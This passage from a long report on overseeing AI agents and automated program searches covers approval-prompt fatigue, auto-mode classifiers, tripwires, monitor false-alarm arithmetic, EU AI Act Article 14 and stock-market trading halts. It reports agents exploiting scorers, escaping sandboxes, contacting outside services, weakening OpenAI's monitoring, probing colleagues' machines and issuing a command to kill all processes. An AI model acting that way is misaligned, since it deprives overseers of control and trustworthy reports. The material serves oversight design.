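In the long cache-eviction run, such a gate would have let someone keep the best legitimate program in the search. But *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* acknowledges that, with only one such run, the researchers could not tell whether the search could reach that program reliably or had just been lucky.

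### When leader review stops being cheap

The count of ten depends on each candidate starting from scratch. If candidates inherit improvements from earlier ones, new leaders appear more often. One simple model is a random walk, where each score equals the previous one plus a random step up or down. *Record Statistics for Multiple Random Walks* (2012) gives the average number of leaders in a long walk as √(4*n*/π), or 113 for 10,000 candidates.

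*Records in stochastic processes* (2012) discusses another model, in which the scores are independent but their average rises steadily. If the scores are exponentially distributed and the average rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation per candidate, a rough calculation gives one leader in about every 100 candidates, which again means about 100 reviews. An agent that keeps improving its best version could resemble either model. Reviewing 113 leaders would take nearly four hours, which is long for one session but possible.

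Repeated exploits can take far more time to review. In the worst scheduling run, more than a third of all candidates used the same exploit. At that rate, 10,000 candidates would require over 3,300 reviews, or about 111 hours of work.

The reviewer would also have to catch every exploit ranked above the best honest candidate. Suppose there are ten, and the reviewer has an 80% chance of recognizing each one, independently of the others. The reviewer then has an 89% chance of accepting an exploit before reaching the honest candidate. In practice, someone who has seen an exploit once will spot later copies more easily, but repairing the scorer after the first exploit is still safer than rejecting copies one by one.

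Reviewing only the top-scoring candidates does not prevent side effects during the search, because a candidate has to run before it gets a score. A candidate scheduler tested on the live database could lose customers' orders and score so badly that no reviewer sees it. That search needs an approval gate before any candidate changes the live database, or a copy of the database to test on.

### How people answer prompts

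These calculations assume that reviewers read every request, but evidence from coding agents suggests that many don't. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, though they may do so because a plan is poor rather than dangerous. Many users also avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had created a rule to approve some shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

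Anthropic hired a research vendor to measure how many dangerous commands people miss. The vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, though testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

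The human reviewers added almost nothing to this check. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

The testers had some reason to be careless because they were not working on their own projects. An engineer responsible for a live database would probably catch more than 13.6%. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. The decline over a session is more likely to hold in other settings, because it agrees with earlier research reviewed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, and they monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else. Both can contribute to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

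Wu and colleagues also surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67% did, and the difference could be due to chance.

Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not aware of one. The link remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

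In one survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without checking them. This may mean that people review more closely when they have something concrete to look at. The survey relies on volunteers describing their own habits, so its percentages may not apply to developers in general.

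Reports of damage suggest that the number and the quality of prompts both matter. Among the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses, failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

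A long record of approvals is a poor reason to give an agent more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue, or a need to get on with their work, rather than because they trust the agent more.

### When output doubles

Larger volumes also affect reviewers who have more time than someone answering an approval prompt. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer wanted to double output with AI. The researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them.

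Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute only a factor of 1.46 to AI. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
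| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People's capacity for careful review barely changed, so the extra pull requests received quick approvals or no human review. By rough arithmetic, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

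Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which could mean some of the earlier review was unnecessary. But He and colleagues warn that the share of reversed changes misses many defects and maintenance problems. The company also encouraged AI use and set no limits on spending, so its experience may not be typical.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI involvement had a formal review by another person. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few heavy users may explain it. Among people who operate fleets of agents, the group most similar to someone running a large search, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to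 below 30%.

### Letting software answer most prompts

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code uses an automated check to answer most approval prompts. It has been the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August 2026.

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A fast first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders those blocks.

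In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents used by Anthropic's employees, which the company counts as false alarms. A person reviewing only the blocked actions would handle about 40 requests in 80 minutes, instead of spending 333 hours on all 10,000. However, auto mode normally tells the agent why it blocked an action and instructs it to find a safer way, rather than asking a person to review the block.

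The system also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorized. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" code as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

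Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the automated check, but users chose their own mode, so the comparison wasn't controlled, and a language model graded the harm.

If an agent makes three separate dangerous attempts and the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each one, at least one gets through 43% of the time. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, an automatic stop similar to a tripwire. This limits how often a blocked agent can try again, but it doesn't stop a dangerous action that the classifier allows the first time.

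### Where a person should still decide

The strongest reason to keep some gates is that a classifier can estimate what the owner of a database would accept but cannot give the owner's consent. Most of the misses in Anthropic's tests were errors about consent, so a person who asks the owner has an advantage over software that infers consent from an earlier message.

Gates can also make somebody accountable. After an accident, investigators can ask the reviewer what they knew and why they approved the system's choice. This is useful only if the reviewer had enough time and information to refuse. Otherwise the company can cite the reviewer's approval, and the blame falls on someone who could not have prevented the accident.

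For irreversible steps, a delay usually does much less harm than a mistake. In one of Anthropic's own cases, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user for a decision. A wait of 18 minutes, or even two hours, would be well worth it to keep a confidential report private.

Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

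It therefore makes sense to check routine actions automatically and require human approval only for the few that could do lasting harm. A reviewer who gets ten requests a day has time to read each one and is less likely to approve them out of habit. An organization can test its gate, as Anthropic's vendor did, by occasionally inserting a request that looks dangerous but does nothing if approved.

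Removing prompts can also add to the work at later gates. Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its team and enterprise customers produce about 25% more pull requests, which someone has to review.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that it classifies as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or identify measures for the organization that uses the system (the deployer) to carry out.

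The people overseeing the system must be able to monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 14 also names automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness may not be enough, since developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of problems with agents were no more careful about approving actions.

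Article 14 explicitly requires an approval gate in only one case. When a remote biometric identification system identifies someone, the deployer may not act on the match until two competent people have each confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

For other high-risk systems, Article 14 sets no limit on how many decisions one person may review or how fast the system may run. A company that sent one reviewer 10,000 requests a day would struggle to call this effective oversight, but regulators and courts will have to decide at what point oversight stops being effective.

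According to the annotated text of *Article 14*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices. A search that only speeds up a company's database would probably fall outside both lists, so its owner could choose whether to install a gate.

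## Tripwires

A tripwire requires a person's attention only after software has stopped the search, whereas an approval gate takes up a person's time even when nothing is wrong. A tripwire has four parts: a signal that software can measure, a threshold, an automatic stop, and a person who decides whether to restart. For the database scheduler, the signal could be how many of the 100 transactions in each workload a candidate runs, and the threshold could be all 100. If a candidate runs fewer, the software starts no more candidates and alerts the engineer, who reads the program and decides what to do.

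A tripwire automates two of the four steps in a correction, noticing the violation and stopping the search. People still have to understand the violation and decide what to do, but the search is not running while they do. Most of this benefit is lost if the software restarts the session by itself after an hour, because then nobody has to look at the violation.

### Four kinds of signal

The simplest signal is an output that breaks a rule, such as a schedule with missing transactions. Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve customers to give a program that fails validation a score of −10,000 or −100,000, so that AlphaEvolve ignores it, and to log the type of failure for later analysis. This provides a signal and a threshold, but the search discards the program and continues, so a customer who wants a tripwire has to make the search stop.

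It makes more sense to stop the run when a program breaks a rule and would otherwise have taken the lead than to stop at every invalid program. Many programs are invalid because of ordinary bugs, and a crash doesn't raise a score. In the long cache-eviction run, only about 12% of new programs passed every stage of scoring, so stopping at every failure would have been impractical.

An implausible jump in the score can also trigger a stop. Vesper, the search system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, packs 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 and scores the sum of their radii. Legitimate programs reached about 2.636, but in runs without screening, some scores passed 10 billion. The researchers excluded every score above 3 from those runs.

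A stop at 3 would never interrupt a legitimate run, because a valid packing cannot score above √(26/π), or about 2.88. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, the area of the square, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal. The stop would still miss an exploit that scored 2.7.

Few tasks have such a clear limit. For the scheduler, an engineer might stop the search whenever a candidate scores more than 20% higher than the best complete program. That would catch the exploit that skipped 99 of every 100 transactions, but not the subtler one that scored only 13% higher.

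A third signal is access to a resource that no legitimate candidate needs. A scheduler reads a list of transactions and returns an ordering of them, so it doesn't need to open a network connection or a password file. The engineer can plant a fake password file and stop the session if any program opens it. This works less well for an agent, which may read many files during ordinary debugging.

Outside contact should itself trigger the stop, whether or not it achieves anything. After an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, OpenAI found other cases of outside contact that its monitors had underrated. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the review of some alerts had treated an agent's failure to get the information it requested as a sign that it had not got out, although its requests had reached outside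 services.

The last kind is a monitor, usually a language model, that reads a whole session and can catch violations that no single step reveals. This takes a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the outside investigators spent about $400,000 on model use to analyze the Hugging Face attack.

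The tripwire must be out of the search's reach, whatever signal it uses, because AI agents can weaken monitoring. The Straits Times article *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that agents doing routine coding tasks in October 2026 weakened parts of OpenAI's monitoring.

### False alarms in a long session

A check that counts transactions gives no false alarms if the engineer has written it correctly. Most other signals sometimes flag honest candidates, and a long search gives them many chances to do so. If a check wrongly flags 0.1% of honest candidates, a session of 10,000 produces ten false alarms on average and is almost certain to produce at least one. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the session to 5%, the rate per candidate, *a*, has to satisfy

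1 − (1 − *a*)^10,000 = 5%,

which gives about 5 in a million.

A stricter threshold also misses more exploits. Suppose the signal follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 0 for honest candidates and 4 for exploits. The table shows how many exploits the check catches at different thresholds.

| False-alarm rate per candidate | Chance of a false alarm in 10,000 candidates | Exploits caught |
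|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 61% |
| 5 in a million | 5% | 34% |

A second check can recover much of this loss. If the software stops only when two checks both flag a candidate, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of a false alarm in the session is about 1%, and the pair catches 67% of exploits. This assumes the two checks make independent errors, and the second adds little if both misjudge the same candidates.

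The rarer exploits are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose a check catches 99% of exploits and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest candidates. If 1% of candidates are exploits, the check gives 99 correct alarms and about ten false ones in 10,000 candidates. If only one candidate in 100,000 is an exploit, it gives about 100 false alarms for every correct one.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarizes a study in which language models reading agents' logs caught about 98% of reward hacking but gave 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If a tripwire had that record, three in five of its alarms would be false, and its operators might soon restart sessions without checking them, much as developers approve prompts out of habit.

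A monitor can raise far fewer alerts. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, an earlier OpenAI system monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or at most one per 10,000 sessions. This rate does not measure how many violations the system missed. The system also reviewed each interaction only after it had ended, so it could not stop the work.

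### Spreading the allowance over a run

An engineer who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm per session can divide that allowance among the candidates. Equal shares work if the number of candidates is known in advance. For a search with no fixed end, candidate number *k* can have an allowance of

5% / (*k* × (*k* + 1)).

These allowances never add up to more than 5%, however long the search runs. But they shrink quickly, from 2.5% for the first candidate to about 5 in a million for the 100th and 5 in 10 billion for the 10,000th. The check would be strictest late in the session, which is a poor fit for an evolutionary search because an exploit may first appear after a thousand rounds.

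Another kind of sequential test combines weak evidence from many candidates. Suppose 1% of honest candidates have an unusually short running time, but 3% of all candidates do once an exploit has begun to spread. The software keeps a score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 3 when a candidate has a short running time, because that is three times as likely if an exploit is spreading, and by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, otherwise. The session stops if the score reaches 20.

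A theorem that the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 implies that the total in an honest session has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however many candidates the search tries. If an exploit is spreading from the start, the total takes about 230 candidates on average to reach 20. Stopping at every short running time would instead cause about 100 false alarms in 10,000 honest candidates.

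A long period without exploits pushes the total far below 1, so the test is slow to detect an exploit that appears late. The engineer can reset the total every 1,000 candidates and raise the limit to 200. Each of the ten blocks then has at most a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, which keeps the chance for the whole session to at most 5%. With the higher limit, detecting an exploit that is present from the start of a block takes about 400 candidates instead of 230.

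The guarantee requires the 1% rate to hold for every honest candidate, regardless of which candidates came before it. In an evolutionary search, a fast honest program can have many fast descendants, which would set off the alarm more often. A test that needs hundreds of candidates also can't protect a live database from a single destructive action.

### Discarding or stopping

When a check flags a candidate, the software can discard it and continue, or it can stop. Suppose 1% of candidates are exploits and the check catches 99% of them, with independent misses and no false alarms. Each new candidate then has a 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, chance of being an exploit that the check misses. If the software discards and continues, the chance that at least one exploit gets through in 10,000 candidates is

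1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 = 63%.

If the software stops at the first alarm, an exploit can get through only if the check misses the first exploit, which happens 1% of the time. This chance does not depend on how common exploits are, and a longer session does not raise it.

Stopping also limits side effects. If candidates run on a live database before they are checked, discarding flagged candidates and continuing allows about 100 exploits to run, while stopping at the first alarm allows about one. But the first alarm comes after about 100 candidates on average, which leaves 99% of the planned search undone.

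The engineer will usually want to restart. If nothing has changed, the next alarm comes about 100 candidates later, with another 1% chance that an exploit gets through first. Completing 10,000 candidates takes about 100 such stretches, so the chance that at least one exploit gets through is again 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Restarting without repairing the cause therefore carries the same risk as discarding and adds about 100 interruptions.

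Suppose the engineer instead uses the first stop to repair the scorer, and the repair removes nine in ten exploits. Even if the software then discards any candidate that sets off the alarm and continues through the remaining 9,900, the chance that an exploit gets through at any point in the session falls to about 10%. If the software also stops at the next alarm, the chance is about 2%.

These figures assume that the check catches 99% of the exploits the search produces, but engineers usually measure a check on exploits they already know. If a tenth of the real ones rely on a mistaken assumption that the scorer and the check share, the check misses all of those, and both methods do worse. The table gives the chance that at least one exploit gets through.

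| Response to an alarm | The check catches 99% of exploits | The check cannot detect a tenth of exploits, and catches 99% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Discard and continue | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| Stop for good | 1% | 11% |
| Stop, then restart without a repair until 10,000 candidates have run | 63% | Over 99.99% |

A blind spot in a tripwire is more dangerous in an evolutionary search. When candidates are independent, a tripwire that misses one exploit usually catches a later one, and the engineer can then look back through the log. In an evolutionary search, the missed exploit can become a parent, and the tripwire will probably miss its descendants for the same reason.

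According to Mediafax, OpenAI repaired the cause of the September incident by adding blocking controls at two independent levels, either of which should be enough to prevent the same kind of access, and by deciding not to put the model involved back into training. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that training was paused for 11 days, ending on 1 October. By contrast, the July repair kept agents off the internet for less than two days.

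A repair can also be too narrow. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi argues that learning from failures works if developers use them to find the underlying problem, but is dangerous if they keep patching the latest symptom. By that standard, a scorer that checks the whole result comes closer to fixing the underlying problem than a check for skipped transactions, which patches a symptom.

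### Vesper's second agent

After the scorer runs a candidate in Vesper, a separate agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper discards any candidate this agent flags, so that it can't become a parent, and continues the search. The agents that write the candidates used either OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex or the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, while the screening agent always used the cheaper one. Each set-up had two runs of 40 million tokens on the circle-packing problem.

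The screening agent flagged about 8% of the stronger model's candidates and none of the cheaper model's. When agents using the stronger model could search a database of earlier attempts, it flagged about 17%. Reading about earlier attempts may have made exploits more common, but two runs are too few to tell.

By contrast, all 120 circle-packing runs by Oved and colleagues ended with a valid best program. The difference may be due to Vesper's agents having full access to their workspace files, including the scoring code.

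The scores reported in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* hardly support its claim that screening improved the stronger model's results. Once the researchers removed impossible scores from the unscreened runs, the best result was 2.63599 both with and without screening. With access to earlier attempts, the screened runs did slightly worse. Screening also used tokens, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates.

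A simple cutoff at 3 therefore did as well as the second agent on this task, where geometry rules out the most extreme scores. On a task without such a limit, the second agent might be worth adding. The researchers report no error rates for it, so we don't know how many of the flagged programs were legitimate, how many exploits it missed, or how much it would help. It was also weaker than one of the models it screened, and it came from the same company, so it may share their blind spots.

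With 8% of candidates flagged, a tripwire would have first stopped these runs after about 13 candidates on average. People could then have made the scoring code inaccessible and started again.

### OpenAI's trajectory monitor

OpenAI built a monitor that is closer to a full tripwire after its long-running model got around a sandbox and a scanner. The monitor reads the session as it happens and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. The user is well placed to judge what they authorized, but wants the task finished and may be too quick to let the model continue.

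To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model started a second coding session with its permission checks turned off, although it didn't need to. In another, it explored other live machines without good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees.

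A third miss is harder to dismiss. When some of the model's processes got stuck, it issued a command to end every process it was allowed to end on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect. OpenAI's rating may be right for that machine, but missing the same command on a customer's live system could be serious.

OpenAI does not report how many cases it tested, the catch rate or the false-alarm rate. It notes that the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour, because of randomness and imperfect recreations of the original situations, so a replay that raised no alarm may have contained nothing to catch. The cases were failures that OpenAI already knew about and had built the monitor to address, so the test offers little evidence about new kinds of failure.

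OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. This is encouraging, but the result depends partly on the same monitor detecting any circumvention. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has been adjusting it to interrupt users less often without weakening it.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the larger system the company had built by late October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how OpenAI handles false alarms. A first screen that takes little compute looks for patterns in the model's internal activity and accepts many false alarms to miss little. A language model then reviews what the screen flags, along with a random 5% of what it doesn't, and passes suspicious cases to an agent that investigates further. The random sample lets OpenAI estimate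 what the screen misses. OpenAI's most advanced training runs and internal coding sessions skip the screen and go straight to the language model for review.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through the new system. The Tribune reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this replay itself and has published no independent validation of it.

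During the September training run, the monitor flagged the outside contact within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but Mediafax reports that the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. An automatic stop at the alert would have removed most of that delay. РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reports that the system can now halt the affected work before anyone investigates, but only in critical cases. In all other cases, it sends an alert and a person has to stop the work.

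### When the monitor relies on the model's reasoning

These monitors read a model's actions and the reasoning it writes before acting. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to misbehaviour than Sol's. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes Astra's system card as calling the change a "substantial decrease".

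OpenAI adds that the evidence of Astra escaping detection comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to try. The company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). *Astra is hard to monitor* says this kind of monitoring will very likely no longer work in a year.

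A weaker monitor discards fewer exploits and is also more likely to stop the search too late. If its catch rate falls from 99% to 90%, the chance that an exploit gets through before the first alarm rises from 1% to 10%. Operators may not notice the decline, because a drop in alarms can look like better behaviour.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accepts that monitoring depends on how reliably a model's reasoning and actions reveal unsafe behaviour, and argues for several layers of protection so that no single layer has to be enough. For some sensitive work, OpenAI also compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. This comparison helps even when transcripts are falsified, as they were in the Hugging Face attack.

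For a narrow task, an engineer can build a tripwire from counts of completed transactions and records of opened files alone, because neither depends on the model's reasoning. If a monitor reads the reasoning, the engineer can measure its catch rate by regularly inserting known exploits. If the monitor catches 45 of 50, the true rate for exploits of that kind is probably between 78% and 97%. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the rate is falling.

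## Evidence from trading halts

Stock and futures exchanges have used automatic trading halts for years. Software can trade in microseconds, so a mistake can repeat thousands of times before anyone understands it. After a market disruption, regulators can demand trading firms' records, and they publish what they find. Their reports describe what happens when software stops a fast process, or fails to stop it, in more detail than most AI incident reports do.

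### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling on news about European government debt. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. they fell more than 5% further within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), by staff of the US futures and securities regulators, points to a brief, severe shortage of buyers. This was clear in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

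Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level and set off another. Software at the exchange operator CME pauses trading when such a chain would carry the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 points either way. It paused E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., and the price rebounded afterwards.

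CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery, because traders could enter, change or cancel orders during it. CME was defending its own product, and we can't tell from a single event what would have happened without the pause. But its explanation is consistent with the behavior of one trader, whose sales made up about 9% of the E-mini's volume. That trader kept selling until about 2:51, while the price was rising, so the recovery did not depend on the trader stopping, and buyers must have come back.

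Nobody can work out in five seconds why a market has fallen. The regulators' staff took 12 days to publish preliminary findings and nearly five months to publish the CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010). The five-second pause could still help because it gave buyers outside the falling market time to respond to a low price. An evolutionary search has no such buyers, so if software pauses it for five seconds, it resumes with the same parents and the same faulty scorer. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports an advisory committee's warning that even for markets, five seconds could be too short after major news.

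The pause also covered only one contract. About 14% of securities fell further than the broader market, some to a penny. Trading firms had posted extremely low bids, known as stub quotes, to meet a requirement that they always offer both to buy and to sell. Sales at stub quotes continued after 2:50, several minutes after the futures pause ended.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, had no automatic stop on the system that failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a small installation error led to a loss of over $460 million.

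In the preceding days, Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to market. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code split a customer's order into smaller ones and used a counter to stop once it had filled the order. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter without retesting the code. The new software reused the setting that had once switched the old code on, so on 1 August the eighth server ran the old code and sent orders without a working counter to stop it.

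In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led Knight to make over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails reporting an error that named the old code. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, its staff generally didn't read them, and no procedure required anyone to act on them. At OpenAI in June 2026, staff read the alert and largely understood it, but let the test continue. For an alert to be useful, someone must be required to read it and must know when to stop the system.

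After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, send alerts or block orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a stop linked to that limit would have acted almost immediately.

Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the orders kept going out. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then ran the old code too, which made the problem worse. If the engineers had first disconnected the system from the market, the failed repair would have done no further damage there.

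Knight had an earlier, smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Checks on orders and limits on prices

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was adopted in November 2010 to prevent such losses and was already in force. It requires brokers to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, looks like a duplicate, or has an implausible price or size. The capital limit works like a search budget because it limits a total rather than a rate. Brokers must review their controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

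Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied with the rule. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, but had not considered what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. Most of the controls checked orders before they entered the router, which then turned 212 orders into millions. The same gap can appear with an agent if software checks the user's request but not the commands the agent generates from it. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

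Exchanges also halt trading in response to price moves, regardless of who is trading. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any single stock that moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes the next version, approved in May 2012. Under this version, each stock has a lower and an upper price band, and trading venues must prevent trades outside them. If the price stays at a band, trading in that stock pauses. The SEC also revised the market-wide circuit breakers, which stop trading in all shares when an index falls far enough.

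| Halt | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| CME's E-mini contract, 2010 | Stop-loss orders would push the price outside a 6-point range | 5 seconds |
| US single stocks, from June 2010 | A 10% move within five minutes | 5 minutes |
| US market-wide, first level, 2015 | S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close | 15 minutes |
| China, first level, January 2016 | Index of 300 large shares moves 5% | 15 minutes |
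| China, second level, January 2016 | The same index moves 7% | Rest of the day |

### More than a thousand halts in one day

On Monday 24 August 2015, US markets opened sharply lower after a sell-off in Asia. The price bands triggered 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds whose shares trade like stocks. The affected products averaged more than three halts each, while about 80% of exchange-traded products had none. A comment letter to the SEC, *The ETF Stress Test of August 24, 2015*, gives a slightly lower total and reports that 216 products halted more than once. One fund halted three times in 18 minutes.

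The rules for restarting trading partly explain why funds were halted repeatedly. The exchange NYSE Arca let a halted fund reopen only within a narrow price range, so a fund that had fallen much too far could not return to a reasonable price in one step. SEC staff concluded that this slowed the rebound and may have caused more delays, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. The fund industry's association, ICI, adds that the exchanges had no common procedure for reopening.

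A bad measurement probably caused some halts. If a security had no trade in the opening auction, the software centred its first price bands on the midpoint between the opening bid and offer, and that midpoint was often misleading. In an analysis cited by the SEC, most halts occurred in securities without an opening trade. The exchanges changed this calculation in July 2016.

The market-wide breaker did not trip that morning, although the market had fallen past the 7% limit. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), whose summary is reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, reports that the official S&P 500 index fell only 5.2%. A large fund that tracks the index fell 7.8%, and the live value of its holdings fell 8%. The index lagged because it used Friday's closing prices for shares that the New York Stock Exchange had not yet opened. By 9:35 a.m.,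 five minutes into the session, the exchange had opened only 38% of its companies in the index.

Investors may have lost nothing by this, because the fund was back above its opening price by 9:40, before a 15-minute halt would have ended. But the breaker relied on old data during the minutes when it was most likely to be needed. A tripwire on an agent would have the same weakness if it read a log updated only once an hour.

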